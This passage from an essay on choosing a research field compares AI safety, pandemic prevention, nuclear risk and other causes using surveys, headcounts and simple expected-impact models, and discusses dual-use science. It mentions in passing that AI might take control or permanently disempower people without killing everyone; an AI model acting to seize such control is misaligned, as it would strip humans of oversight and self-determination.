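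Other groups give different estimates of the risk from AI. 80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* reports three surveys of researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. In 2016 and 2022 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI better than people at most jobs would have an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. In 2019 the median was 2%. Only about a fifth of the researchers replied to each survey. In a survey of about 60 people who work on existential risk, the median chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%. Few people would take such jobs if they thought the risk was tiny, so these figures are probably too high.

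Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what was asked. The estimates from Ord and the survey of 60 people include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, as well as extinction, while the tournament's 3% and 0.38% cover only extinction. Including those futures makes a large difference for AI, which might take control without killing everyone, but little difference for a virus.

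80,000 Hours reports that several expert surveys give an average 0.4% chance per year of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, or about one in three over a century. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war is consistent with this if roughly one exchange in 300 would lead to one. Nuclear war is therefore much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to end humanity, which matters later, when the comparison counts only people alive today.

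### How many people work on them?

The most recent detailed count of AI safety workers, from September 2025, lists organisations and estimates how many full-time staff at each work on safety. The total is about 1,100 people, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The technical side had grown by about 21% a year since 2010. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* gave a total of about 400 people in January 2023, with a 90% range of 200 to 1,000.

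The count probably misses many people. It excludes academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and it seems to leave out many Chinese groups. A researcher at one centre listed with 10 technical staff said it had about 18. The count also includes some people at broad institutes who study AI ethics or the humanities and whose work has little to do with large risks.

Safety staff at AI companies are particularly hard to count. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* describes an estimate by Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, based on LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources. In March 2026 the firm identified 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The first three said this was too low, but none gave another number. The September 2025 count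 included only about 105 people at those three companies. Glass.ai used a wider definition that included, for example, people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. Replacing 105 with 373 would raise the total to about 1,370.

80,000 Hours says that fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing risks from AI, on the widest definition of that work. It estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

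The number of people working in AI safety may soon rise. About 2,000 to 2,500 people are likely to complete AI safety fellowships in 2026, roughly twice as many as were counted in the whole field. If half of them found jobs in the field, it would roughly double in size. But many are junior, and the field has few experienced researchers to supervise them.

The other fields are easier to measure in money. 80,000 Hours estimates that $1–2 billion a year is spent on preventing engineered pandemics. Elsewhere it says only that spending on worst-case pandemics is probably under $10 billion, a ceiling that includes more general health work. If one researcher costs $200,000 a year with equipment and support, $1.5 billion a year pays for 7,500 researchers.

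There is no comparably careful count of people working to prevent nuclear war, so the figure of 2,000 in the table is a guess.

| Field | Existential risk over 100 years (Ord, 2020) | Extinction by 2100 (tournament, 2022): experts / superforecasters | People | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 10% | 3% / 0.38% | 1,100 (count, September 2025); under 10,000 on the widest definition (80,000 Hours, March 2026) | Hundreds of millions of dollars in grants (2026), plus company spending |
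| Pandemic prevention | 3.3% | 1% / 0.01% | 7,500 (from spending) | $1–2 billion (80,000 Hours, March 2026) |
| Nuclear risk | 0.1% | 0.55% / 0.07% | 2,000 (guess) | No figure used |
| Energy and climate risk | 0.1% | Not used | 40,000 (from donations) | $6–10 billion in donations; $1.6 trillion in all finance (80,000 Hours, 2024) |
| General biomedical research | 0.01% (natural pandemics) | Not used | 3 million (from spending) | $600 billion (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) |
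| Fundamental physics | No estimate | No estimate | Over 10,000 at CERN alone | No figure used |

For climate change, the calculation below uses donations instead of the full $1.6 trillion, because most of that money pays for things like solar farms. Using only donations makes the field look more neglected than it is.

### One more researcher in each field

The earlier formula multiplies importance by the share of the problem solved per doubling and by 1.44, then divides by the number of people. Here importance is the amount of existential risk that a full solution would remove. One more researcher means one more person working in the field for roughly a career. The calculation assumes that the extra work does no harm.

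Nobody knows the share solved per doubling for any of these risks, so it makes sense to start by giving all of them Kwa's baseline of 10%. For AI safety, using Ord's estimate:

1. A full solution would remove 10 percentage points of risk.
2. Doubling the field would solve 10% of the problem, removing 1 percentage point.
3. If the 1,100 newcomers shared that equally, each would remove about 9 in a million.
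4. The first newcomer does 1.44 times the average, or about 13 in a million.

Doubling the pandemic prevention field would remove a third of a percentage point of risk. Dividing that among 7,500 people and multiplying by 1.44 gives 0.64 in a million per person.

| Field | Risk removed by doubling the field | People | Risk removed by one more researcher, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 percentage point | 1,100 | 13 |
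| Pandemic prevention | 0.33 | 7,500 | 0.64 |
| Nuclear risk | 0.01 | 2,000 | 0.07 |
| Energy and climate risk | 0.01 | 40,000 | 0.004 |
| General biomedical research | 0.001 | 3 million | 0.000005 |

AI safety comes out about 20 times ahead of pandemic prevention in expected impact. Ord estimates that the risk from AI is about three times as high as the risk from pandemics, and about a seventh as many people work on reducing it, so neglectedness contributes more to the difference than the size of the risk does.

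The twentyfold gap equals 2.6 points on 80,000 Hours' scales, and the organisation is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap is at least 4 points. The gap between AI safety and nuclear risk is about 180-fold, or 4.5 points, which is just above that threshold, but this figure depends on a guessed headcount.

The bottom row shows more about the limits of the measure than about medicine, because very little biomedical research is meant to prevent human extinction.

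### Which inputs change the ranking?

Using the tournament's estimates instead of Ord's leaves AI safety in first place.

| Source of the risk estimates | AI safety | Pandemic prevention | Nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 13 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Tournament experts | 3.9 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

The numbers again show the risk, per million, that one more researcher would remove. The experts and Ord disagree about the size of both risks, but they agree that AI is about three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, so AI safety's 20-fold lead doesn't change. Superforecasters think the risk from AI is much smaller, but that the risk of extinction from an engineered virus is smaller still. Second place depends more on whose estimates are used. Both tournament groups would put nuclear risk ahead of pandemic prevention, the superforecasters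 by nearly 30 times, but by Ord's figures nuclear risk is far behind.

AI safety loses its lead if a researcher believes the superforecasters about AI and Ord about pandemics. She would then get 0.50 for AI safety and 0.64 for pandemic prevention. With Ord's pandemic estimate, the two fields tie at an AI risk of about 0.5%. Someone could plausibly hold both views if they think that people will easily notice and correct a badly behaved AI system but that any competent laboratory could release a virus. Ord's own margin of error isn't enough to reverse the order. If he overestimated AI risk and underestimated pandemic risk by a factor of three each, AI safety would still be about twice as good.

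Headcount alone is unlikely to change the ranking. AI safety would need about 22,500 people before an additional person did no more good there than in pandemic prevention. Growing from 1,100 people at 21% a year, the field would take about 16 years to reach that size. Even under the widest current definition, it has fewer than 10,000 people. To be consistent, a comparison using that definition would also define pandemic prevention widely. Pandemic spending would then be up to $10 billion a year, enough to pay for as many as 50,000 people, and AI's lead would grow again.

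The share of a problem solved by each doubling of research is harder to dismiss. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, the 2017 announcement, suggested that a doubling might reduce the damage from an easy problem by 10–100% and solve only an additional 1% of a slow one. If doubling AI safety research would solve only 1% of the problem, one more researcher would remove 1.3 in a million, still twice the figure for pandemics. But 80,000 Hours calls pandemic prevention unusually solvable, because much of it involves building and distributing things that engineers already understand. At 30% per doubling, pandemic prevention would rise to 1.9 in a million and overtake AI safety. A researcher who agrees with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that nobody has a promising approach to the core AI problem might put AI safety's share well below 1%, and then she wouldn't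 need to be especially optimistic about pandemic prevention to rank it first.

Several modest changes to the assumptions can also reverse the ranking together, even though none of them does so alone. With an AI risk of 3%, a share solved of 3% and a field of 3,000 people, one more AI safety researcher would remove a risk of 0.43 in a million, which is less than one more researcher in pandemic prevention would remove under the original assumptions. All three numbers are easy to defend. A reader can therefore overturn the ranking without an extreme view on any single question, but would have to explain why all the corrections go against AI and none against pandemics.

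The risk estimate and the share solved matter most, because informed people disagree about them by a factor of 50 or more, compared with a factor of about ten for the headcount. Unfortunately, the headcount is the only one of the three that more careful counting could settle.

### Should almost everyone move to AI?

*Longtermists Should Work on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that most longtermists (people who think that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority) should work on AI. It claimed that there is no "AI neutral" scenario because advanced AI will shape the long-run future for better or worse, so people who care about that future can't treat AI as one cause among many. The post acknowledged that switching would be a mistake for some people because of their skills, but predicted that this would be "pretty rare". It argued that AI safety and governance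 need such a wide range of skills that even most longtermists with a biology background should work on AI.

In the most popular reply, a commenter agreed that AI is the largest existential risk but thought the post was too dismissive of other risks. Humanity has to survive until it builds advanced AI, and someone very well suited to preventing nuclear war might reduce existential risk more by doing that than by working on AI.

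With Ord's figures, the formula implies that a biologist should stay in pandemic prevention if her productivity, relative to a typical researcher in the field, would be at least 20 times as high there as in AI safety. For someone in nuclear risk, the required ratio is about 180, or 10 with the tournament experts' figures. A ratio of 20 would be surprising for a new graduate who is good at mathematics and has never worked on either problem, but less so for a virologist who already advises a health ministry and would be a beginner in machine learning.

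80,000 Hours once advised someone who could either take a senior position in international development policy or start at the bottom in emerging technology policy. It thought this person could contribute about 100 times as much in the senior position, and recommended development over AI. It also often encourages people with biology backgrounds to work on pandemics instead of AI. It explained on the forum that the most pressing problem is the one where someone would do the most good if they could be equally successful at anything, and that most people can't be.

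The reply therefore casts doubt on the word "most" in the original claim, but not on the reasoning. Both sides multiply the size of a risk by what a particular person can do about it, but they disagree about how often personal differences exceed the 20-fold gap. The original claim also depends on that gap being roughly right, because if it were only threefold, many more biologists should stay in biology.

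One writer changed his mind about a different part of the calculation. He urged people early in their careers to try technical AI safety research for at least a few months, and he was about 70% confident that more than half of early-career people in effective altruism should do so. At the time, he thought only 100 to 200 people worked on it full-time. He advised people to start with the most valuable work they might be very good at, and to move to the next most valuable option only after finding good evidence that they were unsuited to the first.

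In May 2023 he added a note saying he no longer endorsed the conclusion. He now thought most of them should try to contribute to AI governance, because governance and policy seemed more tractable than he had thought and alignment research less so. He still supported his general rule. His estimate of the danger from AI hadn't fallen and the technical field hadn't suddenly become crowded, so a change in tractability was enough to reverse advice about years of people's careers. That is a reason to be wary of any ranking that uses 10% per doubling for every field because no better number is available.

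Some funders treat AI as by far their largest priority. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on global catastrophic risks, gave 86% of its money to AI and 7% to biology, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). These shares depend partly on which organisations apply, so they don't measure how much more important the fund considers AI. Still, this funding makes AI safety easier for researchers to enter and somewhat less neglected.

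### What biology and physics offer

People who defend biomedical research usually begin with its results. Diarrhoea now kills about 3 million fewer people each year than it did five decades ago, partly because scientists such as David Nalin developed oral rehydration therapy, which is salts and sugar in water. Wars and political famines killed about 2 million people a year on average in the twentieth century, so, as 80,000 Hours points out, work on diarrhoea and similar diseases has saved more lives than world peace would have. AI safety researchers can't produce a comparable count of lives saved, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen.

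Some of this credit belongs to those who delivered the treatment, and some of the gains would have come later anyway. Carl Shulman, who has written on how scientists can do the most good, accepted both points in an essay on Norman Borlaug, the agronomist who bred higher-yielding wheat that helped India and Pakistan feed themselves. Some people credit Borlaug with saving a billion lives. Like Bostrom, Shulman counted only the time gained, but he pointed out that even a small gain in time can save many lives. Malaria killed about 781,000 people in 2009, so eliminating it one day sooner would have saved 2,139 lives, and 40 seconds sooner would have saved one.

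A panel on HIV compared ways of fighting the disease, asked experts how likely a vaccine was, and tried to estimate how much sooner extra funding would bring one. Vaccine research did more good per dollar than providing existing treatments, assuming that raising its annual funding from $900 million to $1 billion would bring a vaccine about five months sooner, on a timeline of 20 to 30 years.

Malaria research received $612 million in 2009, enough for about 3,000 researchers at $200,000 each. If it responds to money in the same way, one more researcher would bring the end of malaria forward by about eleven hours and save about 950 lives. This estimate applies a guess about one disease to another, and it assumes that malaria will still be killing as many people when the solution arrives. Even so, 950 lives is a large return on one career, and the estimate doesn't depend on any view about human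 extinction.

Defenders of physics can't count lives in this way, because the benefits usually reach people through other sciences. Physicists discovered nuclear magnetic resonance while studying atomic nuclei, decades before anyone used it to scan a patient. Biologists use X-rays from particle accelerators to find the shapes of proteins. A physicist can reasonably claim that a better instrument would help hundreds of medical laboratories at once. But such examples include only the discoveries that turned out to be useful. To estimate the value of the next accelerator, researchers would also need to know how many similar projects led to no tools, and how much funders would have achieved by spending the same money directly on instruments.

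Many physicists would say this defends the wrong thing. When a senator asked Robert Wilson in 1969 what a planned particle accelerator would do for national defence, Wilson answered that it had nothing to do directly with defending the country, except to help make the country worth defending. He thought people should want to know what the universe is made of for the same reason they want good painting and poetry.

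The formula can include this value, since importance can be measured in any unit, but it can't determine how to weigh one unit against another. Someone would have to decide how much understanding of dark matter is worth a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction. A physicist who declines to make that judgment can still use the method to compare problems within physics, where neglectedness works as usual. According to 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Ben Garfinkel decided against a physics doctorate partly because so many extremely able people already do physics that he thought it would be hard to contribute much. That reason would have applied even if he had cared only about knowledge.

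### The top of a list of guesses

Suppose someone scores ten equally good fields, and each score is typically too high or too low by a factor of ten. The field with the highest score will usually be one whose score was too high by luck, and on average it will look about 35 times better than it is. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimiser's curse* in 2006. It occurs even when the estimates are unbiased, because the highest estimate tends to be the one with the largest upward error.

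Researchers can correct for this by moving each estimate towards their prior expectation, and moving it further when the estimate is less reliable. If true differences between fields are about as large as the errors, the best guess is halfway between the prior expectation and the estimate on a logarithmic scale. AI safety's 20-fold lead over pandemic prevention then shrinks to about 4.5-fold, assuming the two fields were expected to be equal.

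The order doesn't change if the two estimates are equally reliable, but AI safety could lose its lead if its estimate is much noisier. Its estimate probably is noisier, because epidemiologists can study past pandemics, while nobody has seen an AI system take control of a society.

80,000 Hours seems to make such a correction informally. In 2016 its scores rated AI risk over a thousand times higher than health in developing countries, according to the reference site Effective Altruism Concepts. More generally, 80,000 Hours finds that some problems seem 100 times bigger than others and some 100 times more neglected, which together would make a 10,000-fold difference. It suggests acting as though the differences were more like 1,000-fold. The correction for the optimiser's curse in the example above would be larger, reducing 10,000 to 100.

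### How much future is at stake?

So far the comparison has used risk as the unit. To compare reducing risk with curing diseases, a researcher has to decide how much good humanity's survival would do. Longtermists usually argue that it would do an enormous amount. 80,000 Hours calculates that if the Earth stays habitable for 100 million years and each generation lasts a century, a million generations are still to come.

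The philosopher David Thorstad objects that this sum is inconsistent with high estimates of risk. If humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction every century, it will last about nine more centuries on average, not a million. To have a 50% chance of lasting a million centuries, it would need to keep the risk below about one in a million per century.

Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) uses a model that makes the point precisely. Let each century that humanity survives be worth v, and let the risk of extinction be r in every century. The expected value of the future is then

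v × (1 − r) ÷ r

If people remove a fraction f of this century's risk, they raise the chance of surviving it by f × r. What they gain by surviving, counting this century and everything after it, is worth v ÷ r. The value of their work is therefore

f × r × v ÷ r = f × v

Removing all of this century's risk is worth one century of human life, whether that risk is 1% or 20%. A higher risk makes the work more likely to save humanity, but it also makes the future saved proportionally shorter, so the risk cancels out. A century of human life is still worth a great deal, but far less than a million centuries.

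Longtermists usually reply that the risk won't stay the same. If it is high now because people invented dangerous technologies before learning to control them, and will be very low once they learn, surviving this century could secure an enormous future. Ord calls the present period the Precipice for this reason. Thorstad doubts that there is strong enough evidence for such a fall in risk, which would have to be very large and last a very long time. In a second paper, *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he argues that several well-known calculations leave out the risks that would remain after people had dealt with the one in question.

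The argument has little effect on the choice between AI safety and pandemic prevention, because it lowers the value of both by the same factor. It matters much more for a biologist choosing between pandemic prevention and malaria. If removing each point of extinction risk is worth a million centuries of human life, almost nothing else is as valuable, but if it is worth about one century, ordinary medicine comes much closer. An AI safety advocate could add that a well-designed AI might reduce later risks, which would give AI safety a value that pandemic work lacks. This assumes the optimistic answer to the question Thorstad raises.

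### Counting only people alive today

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that much of the case for reducing these risks doesn't depend on future generations. Governments already decide how much to spend on safety by asking what their own citizens would pay to reduce their risk of death. Shulman and Thornley conclude that by this standard the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes than it does.

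By a rough calculation, reducing the chance that all Americans die by 0.1 percentage points would save about 340,000 American lives in expectation. 80,000 Hours says many American agencies are willing to spend over $1 million to save a life, so this reduction would be worth more than $340 billion to them.

This supports spending on catastrophic risks in general. To decide which risk should come first, a researcher who cares only about people alive today should also count disasters that kill many people but not everyone. Tournament participants answered questions about events that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The results below use those answers, with the same headcounts and 10% per doubling.

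| Field | Chance of catastrophe by 2100: experts / superforecasters | Chance removed by one more researcher, per million: experts / superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 12% / 2.1% | 16 / 2.8 |
| Pandemic prevention | 3% / 0.8% | 0.6 / 0.15 |
| Nuclear risk | 8% / 4% | 5.8 / 2.9 |

On the superforecasters' estimates, nuclear risk ranks equal with AI safety. This tie depends on the guess of 2,000 people, and a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would be much less bad than an AI disaster that killed everyone. But a physicist who cares mainly about people alive today, and who trusts superforecasters more than experts, has a reasonable case for working on nuclear weapons.

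80,000 Hours takes a similar view of its own list of problems. If it set aside future generations and animals but still expected transformative AI by 2030, risks from AI and pandemics would plausibly stay at the top. If it also dropped its views about AI and existential risk, global health might come first.

Medicine and AI safety can be compared by the expected number of lives saved. Using Ord's estimate, and assuming that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, one more AI safety researcher saves about 105,000 lives in expectation. This falls to about 44 with the least favourable inputs from earlier, which are the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction, 1% of the problem solved per doubling, and 10,000 people already at work.

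The malaria researcher, at about 950 lives, falls between these two figures. An average medical researcher saves fewer than either. At Cotton-Barratt's $8,500 per healthy year, thirty years of work costing $200,000 a year adds about 700 healthy years, or about 18 lives if each life saved brings 40 healthy years. So someone with the pessimistic view of AI should prefer malaria research by a factor of about 20, and someone with the first view should prefer AI safety by a factor of about 100, even if they agree about the value of every life.

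## Can research in an important field do net harm?

The formula multiplies three positive numbers, so it can never give a negative answer. It assumes extra work on a problem brings the world closer to a solution, but some results also make a catastrophe easier to cause. A method for redesigning viruses could help one laboratory make a vaccine and a terrorist group make a weapon. Like the benefit of a useful discovery, the harm of a dangerous one comes from its arriving sooner, because people have to live with the danger for longer.

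### What a year of science is worth

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023) estimates the benefits and harms of science as a whole. Matt Clancy, a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, imagined stopping science for one year. People would lose the income and health that the year's discoveries would eventually have brought, but what he calls the "time of perils", when small groups can engineer viruses much deadlier than natural ones, would start a year later.

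He starts with a parent deciding whether a year of science is good for the family. The time of perils adds a chance d of dying each year, and one more year of science makes it start a year earlier, during the child's life. If the child dies in that year, there will be no grandchild either, so the expected cost is 2d lifetimes. The benefits arrive so slowly that only the grandchild gets them. Higher income makes the grandchild's life 0.125% better, and better health adds another 0.261%. The year of science is worthwhile if

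2d < 0.125% + 0.261%

which means that d must be below about 0.19% a year.

Clancy's full model covers the whole world. Its main assumptions are:

- A year without science would eventually cut one year's growth in income per person from 1% to 0.75%.
- Science accounts for 56% of the gains in life expectancy, partly by making people richer.
- Benefits take 74 years to reach the average person: 20 years for a discovery to become a technology and 54 for the technology to spread. The time of perils begins after only 15 years, and an engineered virus could cross borders within weeks.
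- Each year there is a 2% chance that the world changes so much, for example because of advanced AI, that past trends stop being a guide. Distant benefits and harms therefore count for less.

He compares a dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If there is no time of perils, the dollar spent on science does 69 times as much good in his preferred version of the model. The figure is 331 times in a simpler version, mainly because that version assumes that one year's research makes the population grow slightly faster forever.

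To estimate the size of the danger, he used the forecasting tournament that supplied the extinction estimates in the previous section. He converted forecasts about engineered pandemics, from up to 89 superforecasters and only 14 biosecurity experts, into a yearly risk of death.

| Source of the forecast | Added risk of death per year | Return on science, preferred version | Return on science, simpler version |
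|---|---|---|---|
| No time of perils | 0% | 69 | 331 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 68 | 326 |
| Experts | 0.0385% | 48 | 239 |

Clancy likens the superforecasters' figure to one extra pandemic every 48 years and the experts' figure to one every two and a half years, with each pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 was in 2021. Even the experts' figure reduces the value of science by less than a third. The return reaches zero at an added risk of about 0.13% a year in the preferred version and 0.15% in the simpler one, both more than three times the experts' forecast. If the time of perils began next year instead of in 15 years, the return under the experts' forecast in the simpler version would fall only from 239 to 227.

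### When extinction enters the calculation

So far the model has assumed that civilisation recovers from every pandemic. Clancy then added a yearly chance of extinction during the time of perils. He estimated it at 0.00016% from the superforecasters' answers and 0.023% from the experts', which is about 140 times as high.

Whether science does net good or harm now depends on how much the long-run future is worth. With the experts' figure, a year of science does net harm if the future is worth more than 95 years of the present welfare of everyone on Earth, or 472 years in the simpler version. With the superforecasters' figure, those thresholds rise to about 19,000 and 91,000 years. If humanity lasts another nine centuries, as in Thorstad's example of a constant 10% risk, with a population and living standards like today's, then science does net harm if the experts are right and a great deal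 of good if the superforecasters are.

Clancy thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. One reason is that the tournament participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower risks themselves. Another is that experts' mid-range forecasts in an earlier study implied 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, and apparently only one occurred, though a single attack is very little evidence. Clancy also expects AI to make biological weapons easier to build, so the superforecasters' forecasts may be low partly because they underestimated AI progress.

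Even if the experts are right, he thinks there is a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, and a 50% chance that faster science would end the time of perils sooner by producing defences. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

Even a 6% chance can make faster science harmful on balance if the loss is large enough. By a rough calculation from Clancy's figures, faster science does net harm in expectation if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. The calculation ignores any lives that faster science saves by ending the danger sooner. Nine centuries is below that threshold, and a million generations is far above it. Clancy declined to combine the numbers this way because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience. He recommends that funders speed up science in general and pay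 separately for work that reduces the risks.

### Protective technologies first

A researcher can learn little about her own project from an average for all of science. A biologist who studies how beetles digest wood almost certainly doesn't bring engineered pandemics any closer, while a few projects may account for most of the danger. Starting the time of perils one day earlier would cause about 8,400 deaths in expectation under the experts' forecast, and about 460 under the superforecasters'. The malaria researcher in the previous section saved about 950 lives over a career, so the deaths from a single day could far exceed the lives she saved or equal only about half of them, depending on which forecast she believes.

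In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) proposed a principle he called differential technological development, which is to speed up technologies that reduce risk and slow down those that increase it. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*, he offered it as an alternative to slowing all technology.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea for funders and regulators in *Differential technology development* (2022). They distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself, as when carbon capture cuts a power station's emissions. A defensive technology protects people without changing the dangerous one, as an air filter does against an engineered virus. A substitute does the same job with less risk, as when solar power replaces coal. The approach works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and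 can speed up or delay its arrival, and they find that both are sometimes possible.

People often fail to foresee how research will be used. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg describes how Soviet military censors in the 1960s let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber. In other cases the danger is obvious from the start. A powerful quantum computer could break most current encryption, so cryptographers are already preparing codes that it couldn't break.

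The principle affects the choice of project more than the choice of field, because protective and dangerous work often use the same training and equipment. Suppose a field has 100 projects, of which 95 each do 1 unit of good and five each do 10 units of harm. The average project does 0.45 units of good, so the field looks worth joining. A researcher who avoids the five harmful projects does more than twice the average good. One who unknowingly picks a harmful project cancels the work of ten colleagues on beneficial ones.

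In a 1955 article that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that any separation between them would break down within a decade. But Clancy points out that even a few years' delay could be valuable if better defences arrive in the meantime.

### The scientists who decided against mirror bacteria

In December 2024, a group of scientists warned against making mirror bacteria, which some of them had hoped to create. These bacteria don't exist yet, but their molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. Some biologists wanted to make them out of curiosity and for possible uses in medicine. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and that countermeasures would protect only a fraction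 of those at risk. Most of the group had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence of safety emerges, and that funders refuse to support attempts. But they wanted research on mirror-image molecules to continue, because these may make longer-lasting drugs and chemists can produce them without living mirror bacteria. They also wanted most work on building ordinary synthetic cells to go on. A biologist who had planned a career around mirror bacteria could therefore apply nearly all her skills to a different goal.

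Some of the scientists then took the question to their colleagues. *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (Astrobiology.com, 2024) describes plans for meetings in 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in France, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore to examine the findings and discuss prevention. Two members of the group later looked back on the warning in *Mirror life* (Think Global Health). The warning's 38 signatories, who included two Nobel laureates, estimated that somebody could build a mirror organism within 10 to 30 years.

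This was an unusually easy case because the expected benefits were small, other methods could provide most of them, and nobody was close to succeeding. A scientist who is a year away from a valuable treatment and discovers that her method could also help someone make a weapon would give up much more by stopping.

### Does AI safety research speed up AI?

Sandberg writes that AI safety researchers clearly want progress on safety to outpace progress on capabilities (what AI systems can do). They disagree about how to tell the two apart. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop the method to make AI systems follow human intentions. OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT, which brought a great deal of money and attention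 to AI.

Critics argue that research on making AI models reliably do what users want does net harm. It makes the models better products, so companies sell more of them, invest more, and reach dangerous systems sooner. That leaves less time for governments to prepare and for safety research that has no commercial use.

Defenders reply that an AI system can't be safe if it keeps misunderstanding what people want. Making AI learn from fewer examples looks like capabilities research, but it might also let people teach a system their values without an enormous data set, which a company in a hurry might not bother to assemble. A system that can detect its own uncertainty is more useful, and it can also check with a person before doing something harmful. On this view, a researcher who avoids everything that might improve AI will have little left to work on.

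The previous section counted about 11,000 employees at four leading AI companies and 1,100 people in AI safety. If a safety researcher's year of work advances capabilities as much as an average employee's year, it brings dangerous AI forward by about 48 minutes. Everyone in the safety field loses those 48 minutes, a total of a tenth of a researcher-year, so she still adds nine-tenths of a year of safety work. By this rough calculation, her work does net harm only if it advances capabilities more than ten times as much as an average employee's.

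This supports the defenders in most cases, since few safety papers have that much effect on capabilities. But the critics mainly worry about the exceptions, and a method that makes a whole class of products usable could easily exceed the tenfold limit. The calculation also counts lost time only as lost safety research. If governments would have used the time to pass good laws, the limit is lower.

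Some people question whether faster AI is harmful. Sandberg reports the argument that a safe superintelligent AI could reduce other risks, such as engineered pandemics, so delaying it prolongs our exposure to them. *Differential technological development*, an early analysis, used survey results in a simple model and found that faster AI could easily reduce total exposure to the most extreme risks. But this conclusion depended heavily on numbers that are very hard to estimate, and other plausible values reversed it. This gives little reassurance to a researcher whose work speeds up AI, because the benefit depends on the AI being safe when it arrives.

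### If someone else would do it anyway

Researchers often defend dangerous work by saying that somebody else would do it. Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture" is an extreme version of this argument. He suggests that if science and technology continue, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide.

The defence is strongest when the dangerous knowledge is already public. Clancy considers the possibility that published papers already contain everything needed for the time of perils, and that AI will make this knowledge usable whatever biologists do next. Pausing science would then not delay the danger. Under the experts' forecast, with a time of perils that starts now, the return on science in the simpler version is 305 if the period is unavoidable, compared with 227 if a pause would have delayed it by a year. In the unavoidable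 case, the return stays positive however dangerous the period is, because more science doesn't make it come sooner.

When the knowledge doesn't exist yet, whether a ban can work depends largely on how hard the knowledge is to produce. Sandberg reviewed past attempts to restrict technologies and found that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can enforce the rules. They tend to fail when small groups can develop it cheaply and have strong reasons to do so. The American government couldn't stop strong encryption from spreading in the 1990s, because anyone could copy the code. An international ban on blinding laser weapons took effect in 1998, before armies had used them, and interest in them still seems low. By these standards, mirror bacteria are a good candidate for a ban, at least while making them remains difficult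 and expensive.

One laboratory's restraint may achieve little. Suppose ten laboratories could each carry out a dangerous experiment, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. If one laboratory rules the experiment out, the chance falls only to 61%. Sandberg calls this the unilateralist's curse, and it is a reason for scientists to seek a common agreement, as Adamala and colleagues did. Protective work benefits from the same arithmetic, because one willing funder can be enough to start a useful project.

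Even an inevitable discovery can do harm by coming sooner. If a rival would publish the same result nine months later, the researcher who publishes first is responsible for nine months of extra danger and can claim only nine months of the benefits. The rival reduces the size of her impact but doesn't make a harmful result beneficial, so she needs another reason to go first, such as being able to do the work more safely or having a defence ready when she publishes.

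## How much do expertise and personal fit matter?

The formula for comparing fields describes a typical researcher, so an individual researcher has to multiply the result by her personal fit. Even if a typical researcher does ten times as much good in another field as in chemistry, a chemist should stay in chemistry if moving would leave her less than a tenth as productive as she is now.

Retraining makes the move a little less attractive. If the chemist has 30 working years left and spends five of them learning the new field, she keeps 25 productive years, which reduces a tenfold advantage to about eightfold. She could easily lose the whole advantage if she turns out to be bad at the new work.

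Some researchers are far more productive than others, although the evidence on how much is indirect. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham estimate that redistributing the current budget among researchers could raise scientific output as much as increasing the budget by roughly 40% and dividing it as it is now. Part of the gain might come from correcting lopsided funding rather than from backing abler people. They also find it hard to predict which researchers have too much or too little money, so a newcomer can't expect to know her own productivity in advance.

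A researcher's choice of field should depend on how much better she would be in one field than in another, not on her general ability. If she would be ten times as productive as her colleagues in every field, she should make the same choice as they do.

### Two researchers and two vacancies

Suppose AI safety and pandemic prevention each have one vacancy. Ana is an experienced virologist who also programs very well, and Ben has just finished a physics degree. The table shows how much good each would do per year in each job.

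| | AI safety | Pandemic prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 10 |
| Ben | 8 | 2 |

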